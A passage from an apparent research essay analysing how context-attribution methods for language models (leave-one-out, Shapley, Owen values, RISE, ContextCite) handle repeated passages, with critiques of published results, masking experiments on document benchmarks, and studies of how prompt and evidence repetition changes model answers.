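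RISE's Dup-Split is also suspiciously regular, reported as 0.50 ± 0.00 across 20 different prompts. This could happen if Dup-Split is one copy's share of the pair's credit, with a tiny constant added to each score to avoid division by zero. Two copies with equal scores would then always give 0.50, even when both scores are zero, as RISE's formula requires for exact duplicates. If the paper used something like this, we can infer from the 0.50 only that the copies scored the same, not how much credit they received.

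The appendix presents its figures as a breakdown of the main results by type of edit, but no average of 0.74, 0.69 and 0.72 equals 0.31, and no average of 0.07, 0.10 and 0.06 equals 0.50. The two sets of figures must come from different samples, settings or versions of the score. The appendix also reports a Dup-Split for reordering, which by itself creates no duplicates, so either those prompts already contained copies or the measure covers something else. The paper links to an anonymised code repository, and rerunning that code may be the only way to explain these discrepancies.

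Sengupta and colleagues describe RISE's low rank stability in the main comparison as intended, because RISE moves credit away from copies, and its much higher stability in the appendix as evidence of robustness. Either argument could be defended alone, but together they mean that no value of rank stability would have counted against the method.

### Results for overlapping passages

The other experiment uses GPT-2 on 30 examples with an overlap setting of 0.7. Its perturbation baseline is leave-one-out.

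| | Removal gap | SplitIndex |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −3.15 ± 6.77 | 0.8445 ± 0.0914 |
| Leave-one-out | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.0139 ± 0.0749 |
| RISE | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.0139 ± 0.0749 |

RISE and leave-one-out have identical means and spreads on both measures, most likely because the code computed the same quantity for both, or at least ranked the units in the same way. This would make sense, since RISE's raw score is itself a leave-one-out score. Sengupta and colleagues contrast RISE only with attention when they discuss these numbers. The experiment is evidence that leave-one-out and attention behave differently, but it gives no reason to prefer RISE to leave-one-out.

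Leave-one-out has a SplitIndex close to zero, which also counts against the claim that perturbation inflates repeated content. The standard deviation of 30 non-negative numbers is at most √29, or 5.39, times their mean, and it reaches this limit only when 29 of them are zero. Here the mean is 0.0139 and the standard deviation is 0.0749, which is also 5.39 times as large. So if the index is never negative, both methods scored practically zero on 29 prompts and about 0.42 on one. A score near zero could mean that a single passage received all the credit for the shared text, or that neither received any, as happens under leave-one-out when each passage can replace the other.

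The removal gap of 3.79 is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error over 30 prompts is about 1. If the logarithms are natural, deleting the two top units reduced the answer's probability by a factor about 44 times larger, as a geometric mean, than deleting the two bottom units did. But a positive gap is almost guaranteed, because leave-one-out ranks units by how much removing them lowers the answer's probability, and the gap measures that same effect.

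Leave-one-out fails the removal test mainly when the decisive evidence appears twice. Suppose a prompt contains a question, a system instruction and two copies of the passage with the answer. Deleting the question lowers the log-probability by 3, and deleting the instruction lowers it by 0.1. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, but deleting both lowers it by 5. Leave-one-out therefore ranks the question and the instruction above the two copies. If the effects of the
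top two add up, the gap between deleting the top two and deleting the bottom two is 3.1 − 5 = −1.9. RISE would also fail if both copies scored zero. The positive average gap in the experiment suggests that this was rare among the 30 prompts, perhaps because the overlapping passages did not usually share the sentence with the answer.

### The question's share of the credit

Sengupta and colleagues print the scores for one prompt as a representative case. RISE-Lite is a lightweight version of their method.

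| Unit | RISE-Lite | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Passage 1 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Passage 2 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Passage 3 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Question | ≈ 0.00 | 0.92 |

They call the question's 0.92 share of the attribution "structural dominance" because deleting the question disrupts the model's answer whatever the passages contain. They count this as a failure of perturbation. But SQuAD asks several questions about the same paragraph, and the right answer depends on which one the prompt contains, so the score correctly reflects that deleting the question does the most damage.

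It doesn't help a reader compare the passages, but that reader can leave the question out of the comparison, because a passage's leave-one-out score already assumes that the question is present. Rescaling the other four scores gives passage 2 nearly all of the remaining credit. RISE-Lite also ranks passage 2 first, with 39%, but gives 27% to the system instruction. If passage 2 contains the answer, perturbation identifies that passage more clearly than RISE-Lite does.

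RISE-Lite's score of about zero for the question is harder to defend. Under the RISE formula, a question scores zero if the rest of the prompt already determines it. This could easily happen in a sample of 20 or 30 prompts, because each paragraph may occur with only one question. But the question would then also determine the paragraph, so the passages would score zero too. A system instruction with the same wording in every prompt would also score zero. The printed scores therefore probably reflect how RISE-Lite estimates information more than how RISE is defined. This prompt also doesn't test redundancy invariance, because the paper prints no scores for it without the repetition.

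### A sounder test

A better test would compare four versions of each prompt. In the first, the fact or instruction under study appears once. The second adds copies of it. The third puts unrelated text of the same length where the copies were, and the fourth replaces every occurrence of the fact or instruction with unrelated text. Verbatim copies and restatements need separate runs, because a method may detect redundancy only when the wording is identical.

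The version with unrelated text is necessary because any edit can change a model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Harmless rewording changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% alone does not show sensitivity to gender. They matched each rewording to the gender swap by the number of tokens changed, and also tried a fixed irrelevant sentence as a control. In a test of repetition, the added copies lengthen the prompt and push other units further apart, and unrelated text of equal length does the same.

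The attention head from the earlier example shows what the control contributes. The head gives a raw weight of 1 to a fact, 1 to another passage and 8 to everything else. Each added text, whether a copy or unrelated, also gets a weight of 1. The model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 if the fact appears at least once and 0.1 otherwise. The other passage doesn't affect this probability.

| | Fact once | Four unrelated texts added | Four copies added |
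|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, each copy | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Attention, group total | 10% | 7% | 36% |
| Attention, other passage | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Leave-one-out, each copy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, group total | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, other passage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, each copy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Shapley, group total | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley, other passage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

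Compared with the original prompt, repeating the fact raises its share of attention 3.6-fold and reduces the other passage's credit. Compared with the prompt of equal length, it raises the share exactly fivefold and doesn't change the other passage's credit. The other passage therefore loses credit because the prompt is longer, and attention behaves here like a rule that gives each copy a constant score. The unrelated text changes none of the leave-one-out or Shapley scores. Reporting the score per copy, the group total and the scores of other units separately shows which condition a method meets, and this information is lost when Dup-Split combines them into one number.

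Before attributing a change in scores to the method, the tester must check that the model's output distribution stayed the same. Yang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that share no outcomes. The drop from 0.95 to 0.85 gives about 0.02 bits. For a longer answer, the tester can compare the next-token distributions at each position of the original response.

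They then subtract the divergence under the control edit from the divergence under the edit of interest for each prompt, and test whether the average difference is above zero. A test of invariance must instead show that copying changed the distribution no more than unrelated text did. Failing to find a difference in 20 prompts does not show this. The tester should decide beforehand how large a difference counts as negligible, then show that the confidence interval lies below it. The report should also list the scores for prompts with larger differences separately, because repetition may have changed what the model relied on.

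Twenty prompts are also too few to rule out occasional failures. Even if a method doesn't inflate the score of repeated content in any of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

The scores contain noise, especially when a method estimates them from random subsets. *RIFT* measures the effect of a word by replacing it with other words, and the effects of two different replacements correlate at only 0.67 on one set of SQuAD paragraphs and 0.63 on another. Its attribution scores predict the effect of one replacement 93% and 96% as well as the other replacement does, which is close to the best one could expect. The RISE experiments need a similar baseline, because a rank stability of 0.74 would be excellent if scoring the same prompt twice gave 0.75, but poor if it gave 0.99.

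The version without any copies shows whether the content mattered. Deleting only one copy cannot show this, as an older test for predictive models illustrates. In that test, as described by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), Salih and colleagues (2022) repeatedly remove the most important features, retrain the model and rank the remaining features again. They take a large shift in the ranking as a sign that the attribution method is not robust. But when a prompt contains two copies of a decisive fact, deleting one correctly raises the other's leave-one-out score from zero to 0.8, because the remaining copy has become indispensable.

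Yuan and colleagues distinguish between removing one occurrence, which tests whether the output needs that occurrence, and removing all of them, which tests whether the output depends on the fact. Neither test shows which occurrence the model used. In the example above, replacing all five copies lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so the fact is decisive, but leave-one-out gives the group a total of zero. If the probability had stayed at 0.9, as it might for an instruction that has no effect on GPT-2's output, a total of zero would have been correct.

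## Removing every copy at once: evidence from long documents

The leave-one-out score applies the legal but-for test to prompts. Under this test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Without Suzy's rock, Billy's would still have shattered the bottle, and vice versa, so by this test neither throw caused the damage. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Two copies of a decisive passage overdetermine the answer in the same way, and only removing both at once shows that the answer depends on them.

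### Causes that are each enough

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl also apply the but-for test under changed circumstances, which they call contingencies. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks and either rock alone would be enough to produce the outcome, the outcome would have depended on Suzy's throw if Billy had not thrown. Her throw therefore counts as a cause, and so does his by the same reasoning. Likewise, a copy of a passage is a cause of the answer if the answer would depend on it once the other copies were removed.

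Halpern and Pearl exclude contingencies that interfere with the process that actually caused the outcome. Suppose fire A burns down a house shortly before fire B would have reached it. If A had never started, the outcome would have depended on B, but B did not burn the house down, so this contingency is excluded. To apply the same exclusion to two copies in a prompt, one would have to know which copy the model used, and the model's answers to shortened prompts do not show this.

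*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, extends this account by giving each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before a given vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. With k copies of a decisive passage, the other k − 1 must be removed before the answer depends on a given copy, so each copy's degree is 1/k. This equals the copy's Shapley value when nothing else affects the answer.

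The two scores differ when the answer also needs another fact. In the earlier example, five passages state that Alice is taller than Bob, and one states that Bob is taller than Charlie. Each of the five has a degree of 1/5, so their degrees total 1, the same as for a single copy. Their Shapley values total 1/6, compared with 1/2 for a single copy. The sixth passage has a degree of 1, so the six degrees add up to 2 and cannot be read as shares of the effect.

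*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a simpler definition, which lets us hold other events as they actually were but not change them. Since Billy did throw, we cannot test Suzy's throw by supposing that he didn't. The cause is then the two throws together, and each throw is only part of it. The definition also requires the cause to be minimal, which excludes irrelevant events. If five copies each suffice for an answer, the cause of that answer is therefore the set of all five. Set-level masking, which removes every copy of a piece of content at once, tests for this kind of cause.

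Mueller argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that research on the inner workings of neural networks faces the same problem. Researchers often switch off one component at a time, such as a neuron or an attention head, and look for a change in the output. If two components do the same job, neither seems to matter. But Mueller cautions that nobody had yet shown exact overdetermination inside a large language model. Components that push the output in the same direction usually each have a measurable effect. Copies in a prompt may likewise each raise the probability of an answer slightly, even though one is enough to produce it.

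Mueller suggests, among other things, counting a component as a cause if switching it off weakens the behaviour or if activating it produces the behaviour. For prompts, this means using the leave-one-out score and the standalone score together. If a prompt contains two copies of a passage that is sufficient by itself, this method finds both, because each has a high standalone score. It misses the repeated passage about Alice and Bob, because removing one copy doesn't change the output and one copy alone isn't enough to produce it.

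Finding that passage requires removing sets of units. Mueller considers greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time, to be a reasonable compromise when there are too many combinations to try. But removing the first four of five copies changes nothing, so the search has nothing to guide it until the last copy is removed. The text of the prompt is a better guide because it shows which units state the same thing.

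### How often documents repeat a fact

Yuan and colleagues study repetition in long PDF documents with text, tables and charts. In one of them, a chart on page 7 shows that 92% of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The text on page 7 also gives this figure, as do a chart and a sentence on page 34. A benchmark question asks for this figure, but the benchmark lists only the first chart as the source of the answer. If the model still answers 92 when that chart is covered, the chart was not necessary, but the answer may still depend on the information in it.

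If two regions of a document state the same fact, the model's answer survives the removal of either one but not of both. Testing whether the answer needs a particular region is therefore separate from testing whether it depends on the fact. Neither test can show which region the model read, because the results would be the same whichever one it used.

Yuan and colleagues sampled questions from two benchmarks to measure how common copies are. A strict copy gives the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" is only a loose copy of "33%". In MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of 154 test questions had a strict copy outside the annotated region. In MMDocRAG, each question comes with 15 candidate passages and images that a search program retrieved. For 28.1% of 196 questions, a candidate outside the annotation supplied a required fact by itself.

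These rates are probably too low. The language model Claude did all the annotation, and two human reviewers checked 30 questions from each benchmark. They confirmed nearly all the copies Claude had found, but in each benchmark both reviewers also found copies in 2 of the 15 questions it had labelled copy-free. Correcting for this raises the estimates to 30–33% for MMLongBench-Doc and 34–36% for MMDocRAG, though the correction is based on only 15 questions per benchmark. An earlier sample from MMLongBench-Doc gave 43%, and Yuan and colleagues cannot fully explain the difference.

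Repetition also depends on the type of document. Across both MMLongBench-Doc samples, 54% of questions about financial reports have a strict copy, compared with 4% for tutorials. For 16 of the 30 test questions with copies, a copy is in a different medium from the annotated region, typically a sentence that restates a value from a chart. A program that compares only wording would miss many of these copies.

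Ignoring copies also distorts the scores of systems that search for or cite evidence. On 46 questions whose evidence has a strict copy on another page, counting that page as correct raises the accuracy of the top search result by 13 to 24 percentage points. MMDocRAG gives credit for each annotated passage, even when some repeat one another, so a system that cites one sufficient passage scores lower than a system that cites them all. Giving credit once per fact instead reverses 11% of the pairwise rankings among 65 systems. One version of Qwen2.5-14B, which cites few passages, rises from 20th to 4th, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet drops from 9th to 19th.

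### Masking one region and masking all

For the masking experiment, Yuan and colleagues selected 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 control facts whose key words or numbers appeared only in the annotated region. They gave each model six pages, including the annotated page and, if there was one, the page with the copy. They covered lines of text with grey boxes or, for the text-only model, replaced them with a marker. The table shows what happened to the answers that were correct before masking.

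| Model | Correct answers with a copy present | Survive masking of the annotated region | Survive masking of every copy | Survive only the first mask | Controls that survive masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 25 (86%) | 9 (31%) | 16 (55%) | 8 of 51 (16%) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 20 (77%) | 8 (31%) | 12 (46%) | 11 of 54 (20%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 30 (94%) | 17 (53%) | 13 (41%) | 25 of 75 (33%) |
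| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 19 (76%) | 5 (20%) | 14 (56%) | 5 of 44 (11%) |

Depending on the model, between 41% and 56% of correct answers survived when only the annotated region was masked but failed when every known copy was masked. The miss rate is higher among the answers that failed under the full mask, which are the ones that depended on the fact. Masking one region missed this dependence in 16 of 20 such answers for Qwen2.5-VL, 12 of 18 for InternVL3, 13 of 15 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 14 of 20 for Qwen3, which is at least two thirds for every model.

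The full mask covers more text, which could by itself disrupt the answers. Random masks of the same area changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of answers, so the amount of text masked explains little of the effect. The estimates are imprecise, with 25 to 32 answers per model, but every 95% interval for the effect starts above 22%.

Two models failed a validity check that Yuan and colleagues had set in advance. The check used control questions that a model could not answer without the document. When the only region stating the fact was masked, the model's answer should survive in no more than 20% of cases. The survival rate was 14.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.6% for Qwen3, but 20.4% for InternVL3 and 28.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. By this rule, masking is not a validated test for the two models that failed.

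They then read the surviving answers to find out why. In 8 of 11 cases for InternVL3 and 14 of 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol, the fact was still available in the six pages. Some pages restated it in words the text search had missed, and others showed it in a picture. In two of InternVL3's cases and three of GPT-6.1 Sol's, the model could count or infer the answer from what remained. Masking copies cannot remove a fact that can be worked out from other facts, such as a profit figure that follows from revenue and costs. The other five of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers came from its memory of the public source.

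The failed check makes the last two columns of the table less reliable, because an answer that survives every mask may still depend on the fact. It does not undermine the main result, because an incomplete mask lets answers survive both tests and so reduces the measured difference between them.

Every copy item in the experiment had a copy in the input by design, so the experiment does not measure how often the problem occurs in practice. In the MMLongBench-Doc test sample, 26 of 154 questions have a strict copy on another page. For about half of these questions, a keyword search returns both pages among its top five. If masking one region misleads for roughly half of the correct answers with both copies in the input, as in the experiment, it would mislead on about 4% of all correct answers when the model reads five retrieved pages, and about 8% when it reads the whole document.

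The experiment also records only whether an answer stays correct. A leave-one-out score based on log-probability might still show a drop when one copy is removed, as Mueller's caution suggests. The answers stayed correct without a particular copy, but that copy may still have contributed to them.

EVICT, a method for withholding unreliable answers, is one of two existing applications that rely on masking a single region. It masks the region a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer doesn't change. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the annotated region, EVICT would withhold 86% of the model's correct answers when another copy of the fact was present. But only 18% of the boxes the model drew overlapped the fact at all, so this experiment cannot show how EVICT performs in deployment.

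The DocAttriBench benchmark uses masking to decide which region supports an answer and filters out ambiguous cases. Among the single-page questions that Yuan and colleagues annotated, it keeps 68% of those without copies but only 37% of those with copies. The filter may be reasonable for producing clear labels, but it makes an attribution method that fails on repeated facts look better than it should.

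### ContextCite on the same documents

Yuan and colleagues also ran *ContextCite* on the text version of these pages with Qwen3-4B. This method fits a linear model to the results of randomly shortened contexts. The highest-ranked annotated block had an average rank of 2.7 without a copy and 13.0 with one. With a copy, its score was about a third of the score of a block without copies. The combined score of all blocks that stated the fact was about the same as that of a single block without copies.

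A user who looks only at the five highest-scoring blocks would therefore often miss a fact that the answer depends on. Adding up the copies' scores recovers the fact's importance. Repetition divided the credit among the copies and left the total roughly constant, which is the opposite of the inflation that Sengupta and colleagues attribute to perturbation methods.

The result is close to what the earlier table for k copies predicts. ContextCite's scores approximate Banzhaf values because each block had a 1/2 probability of being in each random context. So if one copy is enough, the total should stay the same with two copies and fall to three quarters with three. The measured averages cannot distinguish these cases, particularly as the scores are not adjusted for answer length. The scores are also unstable for individual prompts. When the number of shortened contexts doubled from 64 to 128,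 the new block scores had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with the old ones.

### Scoring groups of copies

If the copies are known, an attribution method can treat them as one unit, score that unit against the others, and then divide its score among its members. The classical way to do this is the Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for players who have formed alliances. Like the Shapley value, it averages what each unit adds over many orders, but it uses only orders in which the members of a group arrive one directly after another. In symbols, for a unit i in a group g,

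ψᵢ = Σ_R Σ_T |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! · |T|! (|g| − |T| − 1)! / |g|! · [v(Q_R ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q_R ∪ T)].

m is the number of groups, and a unit without copies forms its own group. R runs over all sets of groups other than g, and Q_R contains every unit in those groups. T runs over all subsets of g that do not contain i.

Under the Owen value, a group's total is its Shapley value when each group counts as a single player. Adding an exact copy of a unit to that unit's group doesn't change v for any combination of complete groups, so every group's total stays the same. The Owen value therefore meets the requirements that the group's total stay constant and that other units' scores not change, and its scores still add up to the effect of the whole prompt.

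The table applies three rules to the two earlier examples as the number of copies rises from one to five. In the height example, the answer needs both the repeated fact and one other passage. In the museum example, either the repeated rule about Mondays or the notice about repairs is enough on its own.

| Rule | Heights: copies, total | Heights: other passage | Museum: copies, total | Museum: repair notice |
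|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.50 → 0.17 | 0.50 → 0.83 | 0.50 → 0.83 | 0.50 → 0.17 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.83 | 0.50 → 0.17 |
| Owen, copies grouped | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

Using Owen values means losing symmetry between individual units. In the museum example, each of the five copies has an Owen value of 0.1 and the repair notice has 0.5, although any of the six passages would have had the same effect on the answer. This is acceptable for comparing the two reasons for the museum's closure, but misleading for comparing passages.

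For exact copies, the Owen value gives the same scores as deleting all but one copy, computing Shapley values and dividing the remaining copy's score equally. For copies that differ slightly, the Owen value is better suited than deletion. Suppose two passages state a fact that adds 0.6 to v, and the second also contains a detail that adds 0.2. Their effects do not depend on other units. If the first passage is added first, it gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.2. In the other order, the second gets 0.8 and the first gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives Owen values of 0.3 and 0.5. Deleting the second passage before scoring would have lost the detail.

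Grouping can also save computation. A prompt with 20 units has over a million subsets, but if five of the units are copies of one instruction, grouping them leaves 16 groups. Those have 65,536 combinations, which are enough to compute every group's total.

Jiang and colleagues use a related idea for teams of language models. A language model judges which expressions mean the same, and equivalent expressions are merged into one node of a graph before credit is divided. The credit goes to the models that produced the content rather than to the contents themselves. Jiang and colleagues prove that their scores equal ordinary Shapley values whenever those are well defined in their framework. If five models supply one fact and a sixth supplies another that the answer also needs, the five would still share only 1/6 of the credit. To keep a fact's total credit constant however many models supply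 it, the method must group the recipients of credit as well as the expressions.

### When near-copies form a chain

The Owen value requires every unit to belong to exactly one group, and exact copies can be grouped this way. If a has the same effect as b in every context, and b has the same effect as c, then a has the same effect as c, because replacing a with b and then b with c doesn't change v. Having the same effect is therefore a transitive relation, and it divides the units into separate groups.

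Having nearly the same effect is not transitive. Suppose two units count as near-copies when replacing one with the other changes v by at most 0.05. If each of ten units is a near-copy of the next, replacing the first with the last could change v by as much as 0.45.

Matching passages by meaning has the same problem. Suppose three passages give the share of voters who supported a proposal as 33.4%, about a third, and 32.9%. The vague figure is consistent with both precise ones, but the precise ones contradict each other. A program that links every matching pair would put all three passages in one group. If the model answers "33.4%", masking this group would remove evidence against the answer along with the evidence for it.

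Requiring every pair in a group to match avoids that, but then the vague passage must be grouped with one precise figure or the other. Suppose the answer is "about a third" and any of the three passages is enough for it. If the vague passage is grouped with the 33.4% passage, those two each have an Owen value of 1/4 and the 32.9% passage has 1/2. Grouping it with the 32.9% passage instead doubles the 33.4% passage's score and halves the 32.9% passage's, although the choice between the two groupings is arbitrary.

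The relation between such statements is also not symmetric, because "33.4%" establishes that the share is about a third, but "about a third" does not establish 33.4%. Yuan and colleagues avoid chains by comparing every candidate with one fixed statement of the fact. This is enough for masking, which needs only the set of regions that state a particular fact. But sets built from different fixed statements can overlap, so this approach does not give the separate groups that the Owen value requires.

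### Finding the copies automatically

Yuan and colleagues' detector starts from the region under test. Qwen2.5-VL writes down the fact that the region provides and lists its key words and numbers. A search then collects other blocks of text that contain those words or seem relevant. Finally, Qwen2.5-VL checks whether each candidate states the same fact with the same value.

The detector found 47% of the annotated copy pages (recall 0.47), and 50% of the pages it accepted were annotated copies (precision 0.50). A reviewer then examined 28 pages that the detector had accepted but the annotation did not list, and found genuine copies on ten. Counting these raised precision to 0.68 and recall to 0.55, still below the recall target of 0.70. Some copies were missed before verification because the initial search reached only 77% of the annotated copy pages. Accepting every candidate with a key word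 or number raises recall to 0.88, but precision drops to 0.25 because a number such as 41% often recurs with another meaning.

A missed copy matters much more for masking than for the Owen value. If one of five copies stays in the prompt, the answer may not change at all, and the test then shows no dependence on the fact. In the height example, if the Owen value treats four copies as one group and the fifth as another, the five copies' total falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is wrong but still shows that the fact matters. Missed copies also become more likely as the number of copies grows. If the detector found each copy independently with probability 0.55, it would find all four other copies of a fact only 9% of the time.

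The detector nevertheless did fairly well in the masking experiment, where it only had to find copies within six pages. It found at least one copy for 21 of the 29 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly. For three models, masking the regions it found reduced answer survival from 76–86% to 32–38%, which is 78% of the reduction achieved by masking every annotated copy. For GPT-6.1 Sol, survival fell only from 93.8% to 68.8%.

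Masking every block that contains a key word or number, without verification, reduced survival further, to between 8% and 21%. But it masked three times as much area as the detector did, and only 27% of the additional blocks contained known copies, compared with 61% for the detector. It also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5% of the control questions, compared with 3.3% for the detector.

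The narrow mask tends to leave copies behind and the broad one tends to remove unrelated text, so a tester can learn more by using both. If the answer fails under the narrow mask, it probably depends on the fact, because little else is missing. If the answer stays the same under the broad mask, it probably does not depend on any passage that contains those words or numbers.

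## When repetition itself changes the model's answer

In the masking experiments, one copy of a fact was usually enough for the answer, so the main effect of further copies was that leave-one-out tests failed to detect the fact's importance. In other prompts, a second copy makes an answer more likely or changes it. The main objection to redundancy invariance rests on these cases.

### The objection

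An explanation of an output should report what made the model more likely to produce it. Repetition sometimes has this effect, so an explanation whose scores ignore repetition is sometimes false.

Sengupta and colleagues can hardly reject the premise about explanations, because they want to identify the parts of the context that a model used. Once we grant it, the conflict follows from arithmetic. If the scores must sum to D, the effect of the whole prompt, then the group total and the scores of other units can all stay the same after copying only if D does too. Suppose an instruction is the only unit that matters, and four added copies raise D from 0.4 to 0.7. The extra 0.3 must go either to the copies, which changes the group total, or to units that had no effect. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often, and by how much, repetition changes the output of real models.

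### Repeated prompts and instructions

The clearest evidence comes from repeating the whole prompt. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek one copy of each prompt, then two copies in a row, without asking for step-by-step reasoning. Repetition significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly lowered it in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, we would expect only about seven significant results, half of them losses.

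On a task designed to show the effect, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to give the 25th name in a list of 50. Repeating the prompt raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so length alone doesn't explain the gains.

The gains nearly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Of 28 combinations, repetition helped in five, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because models often begin such reasoning by restating parts of the prompt.

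Repeating only the question has much less effect. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) put the question into the prompt one, three or five times. They tested five models on 500 questions from each of three datasets and found no significant change in any setting. The largest gain was six percentage points, for Llama-3.1 on HotpotQA without the accompanying passage. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about four points, so the experiment rules out large effects better than small ones. It also measured only accuracy, which can stay the same while the probability of each answer changes.

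The effect of repeating an instruction varies between models. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) asked models to judge from 1,000 social media posts whether each poster was depressed. The prompt told them to answer only yes or no, and a second version repeated this in an extra line at the end. The extra line improved the results of Mistral-based models by over 10% and those of most others by 1–2%, but Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse. Since the line concerns the format of the answer, some of the gain may come from replies that were easier to score, not from better judgements.

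### Repeated evidence

Retrieved documents often disagree, and the number on each side can affect the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) tested this on 200 questions that each had two correct answers. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had between one and three. When Llama-3.3-70B received all the documents in one prompt, its performance fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. The paper attributes this to a growing tendency to leave out the answer with less support. All the documents were factual and relevant, so misinformation cannot explain the drop. But documents that support the same answer may each add evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what effect copies would have.

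*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tests models on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each model first answered without documents, then received up to ten paragraphs that all contradicted its answer. In one condition the paragraphs came from different documents, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often the answers flipped on a sample of 200 questions and, when they did, how many paragraphs it took on average.

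| Model | Flips, different documents | Flips, paraphrases | Paragraphs needed, different documents | Paragraphs needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last column supports the second premise. If one paragraph had always been enough, the average would be 1, so some answers flipped only after the model had received the same content again. Wording may explain part of this, since each paraphrase gives the answer another chance to flip. Harmless rewording alone changed 14.1% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in the medical experiment described earlier. A control with unrelated text would have helped to separate the effect of repetition from that of wording.

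The evidence that paraphrases persuade better than different documents is weaker. Paraphrases did better in all four models, but with 200 questions the gaps for Llama and Qwen are only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the conditions as independent samples. The advantage also depends on the number of paragraphs, because different documents flipped more of Llama's answers when there were only one or two. When the prompt already contained a paragraph on each side, flips became rarer and adding more paraphrases soon stopped affecting Llama's answers, though in some smaller models paraphrases could still flip more answers than different documents.

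Repeated claims can also seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect in people. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) looked for this effect in four small models in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* Each model acted as a social media user and went through five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The experiment used 100 statements and produced 336,000 ratings. The table gives the estimated difference between repeated and new statements.

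| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues find a clear illusory truth effect only in Gemma. Qwen gave repeated statements higher ratings on every measure, which looks more like a general preference for the familiar. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but less important and less interesting, so even within one model the direction of the effect depends on which output is explained.

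These numbers don't isolate repetition, however, because they compare five appearances with none. A single appearance might have produced the whole increase.

Context can make a model more likely to accept a false claim even without mentioning it. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) gave five models texts from other subject areas before asking about wind energy. The texts neither stated the false claims nor offered evidence about them, yet all five models accepted these claims more often, and the increase was 14 percentage points larger than for true statements. Researchers who compare a repeated claim with an empty prompt could mistake this effect for an effect of repetition. Bouleimen and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model rate repeated and new statements in the same context.

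### Why a second occurrence can differ from the first

In most language models, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. If a prompt lists answer options before the question, the model processes the options without access to the question. When the whole prompt appears twice, every token in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy. Leviathan and colleagues explain their gains from repetition this way, and the gains were indeed larger when the options came before the question.

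The account doesn't predict every case. Shaier and colleagues also placed the question both before and after the passage, so the model could process the passage with the question already available. This didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini answered 56% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 58% when the question came only at the end.

Removal tests cannot reveal the asymmetry between the two copies. Deleting either one leaves the same single prompt, so both copies get the same leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores, even though the model can do computation at the second copy that it could not do at the first. If we use accuracy in place of v in the task with the 50 names, each copy has a leave-one-out score of 0.76. RISE would give both copies a score of zero.

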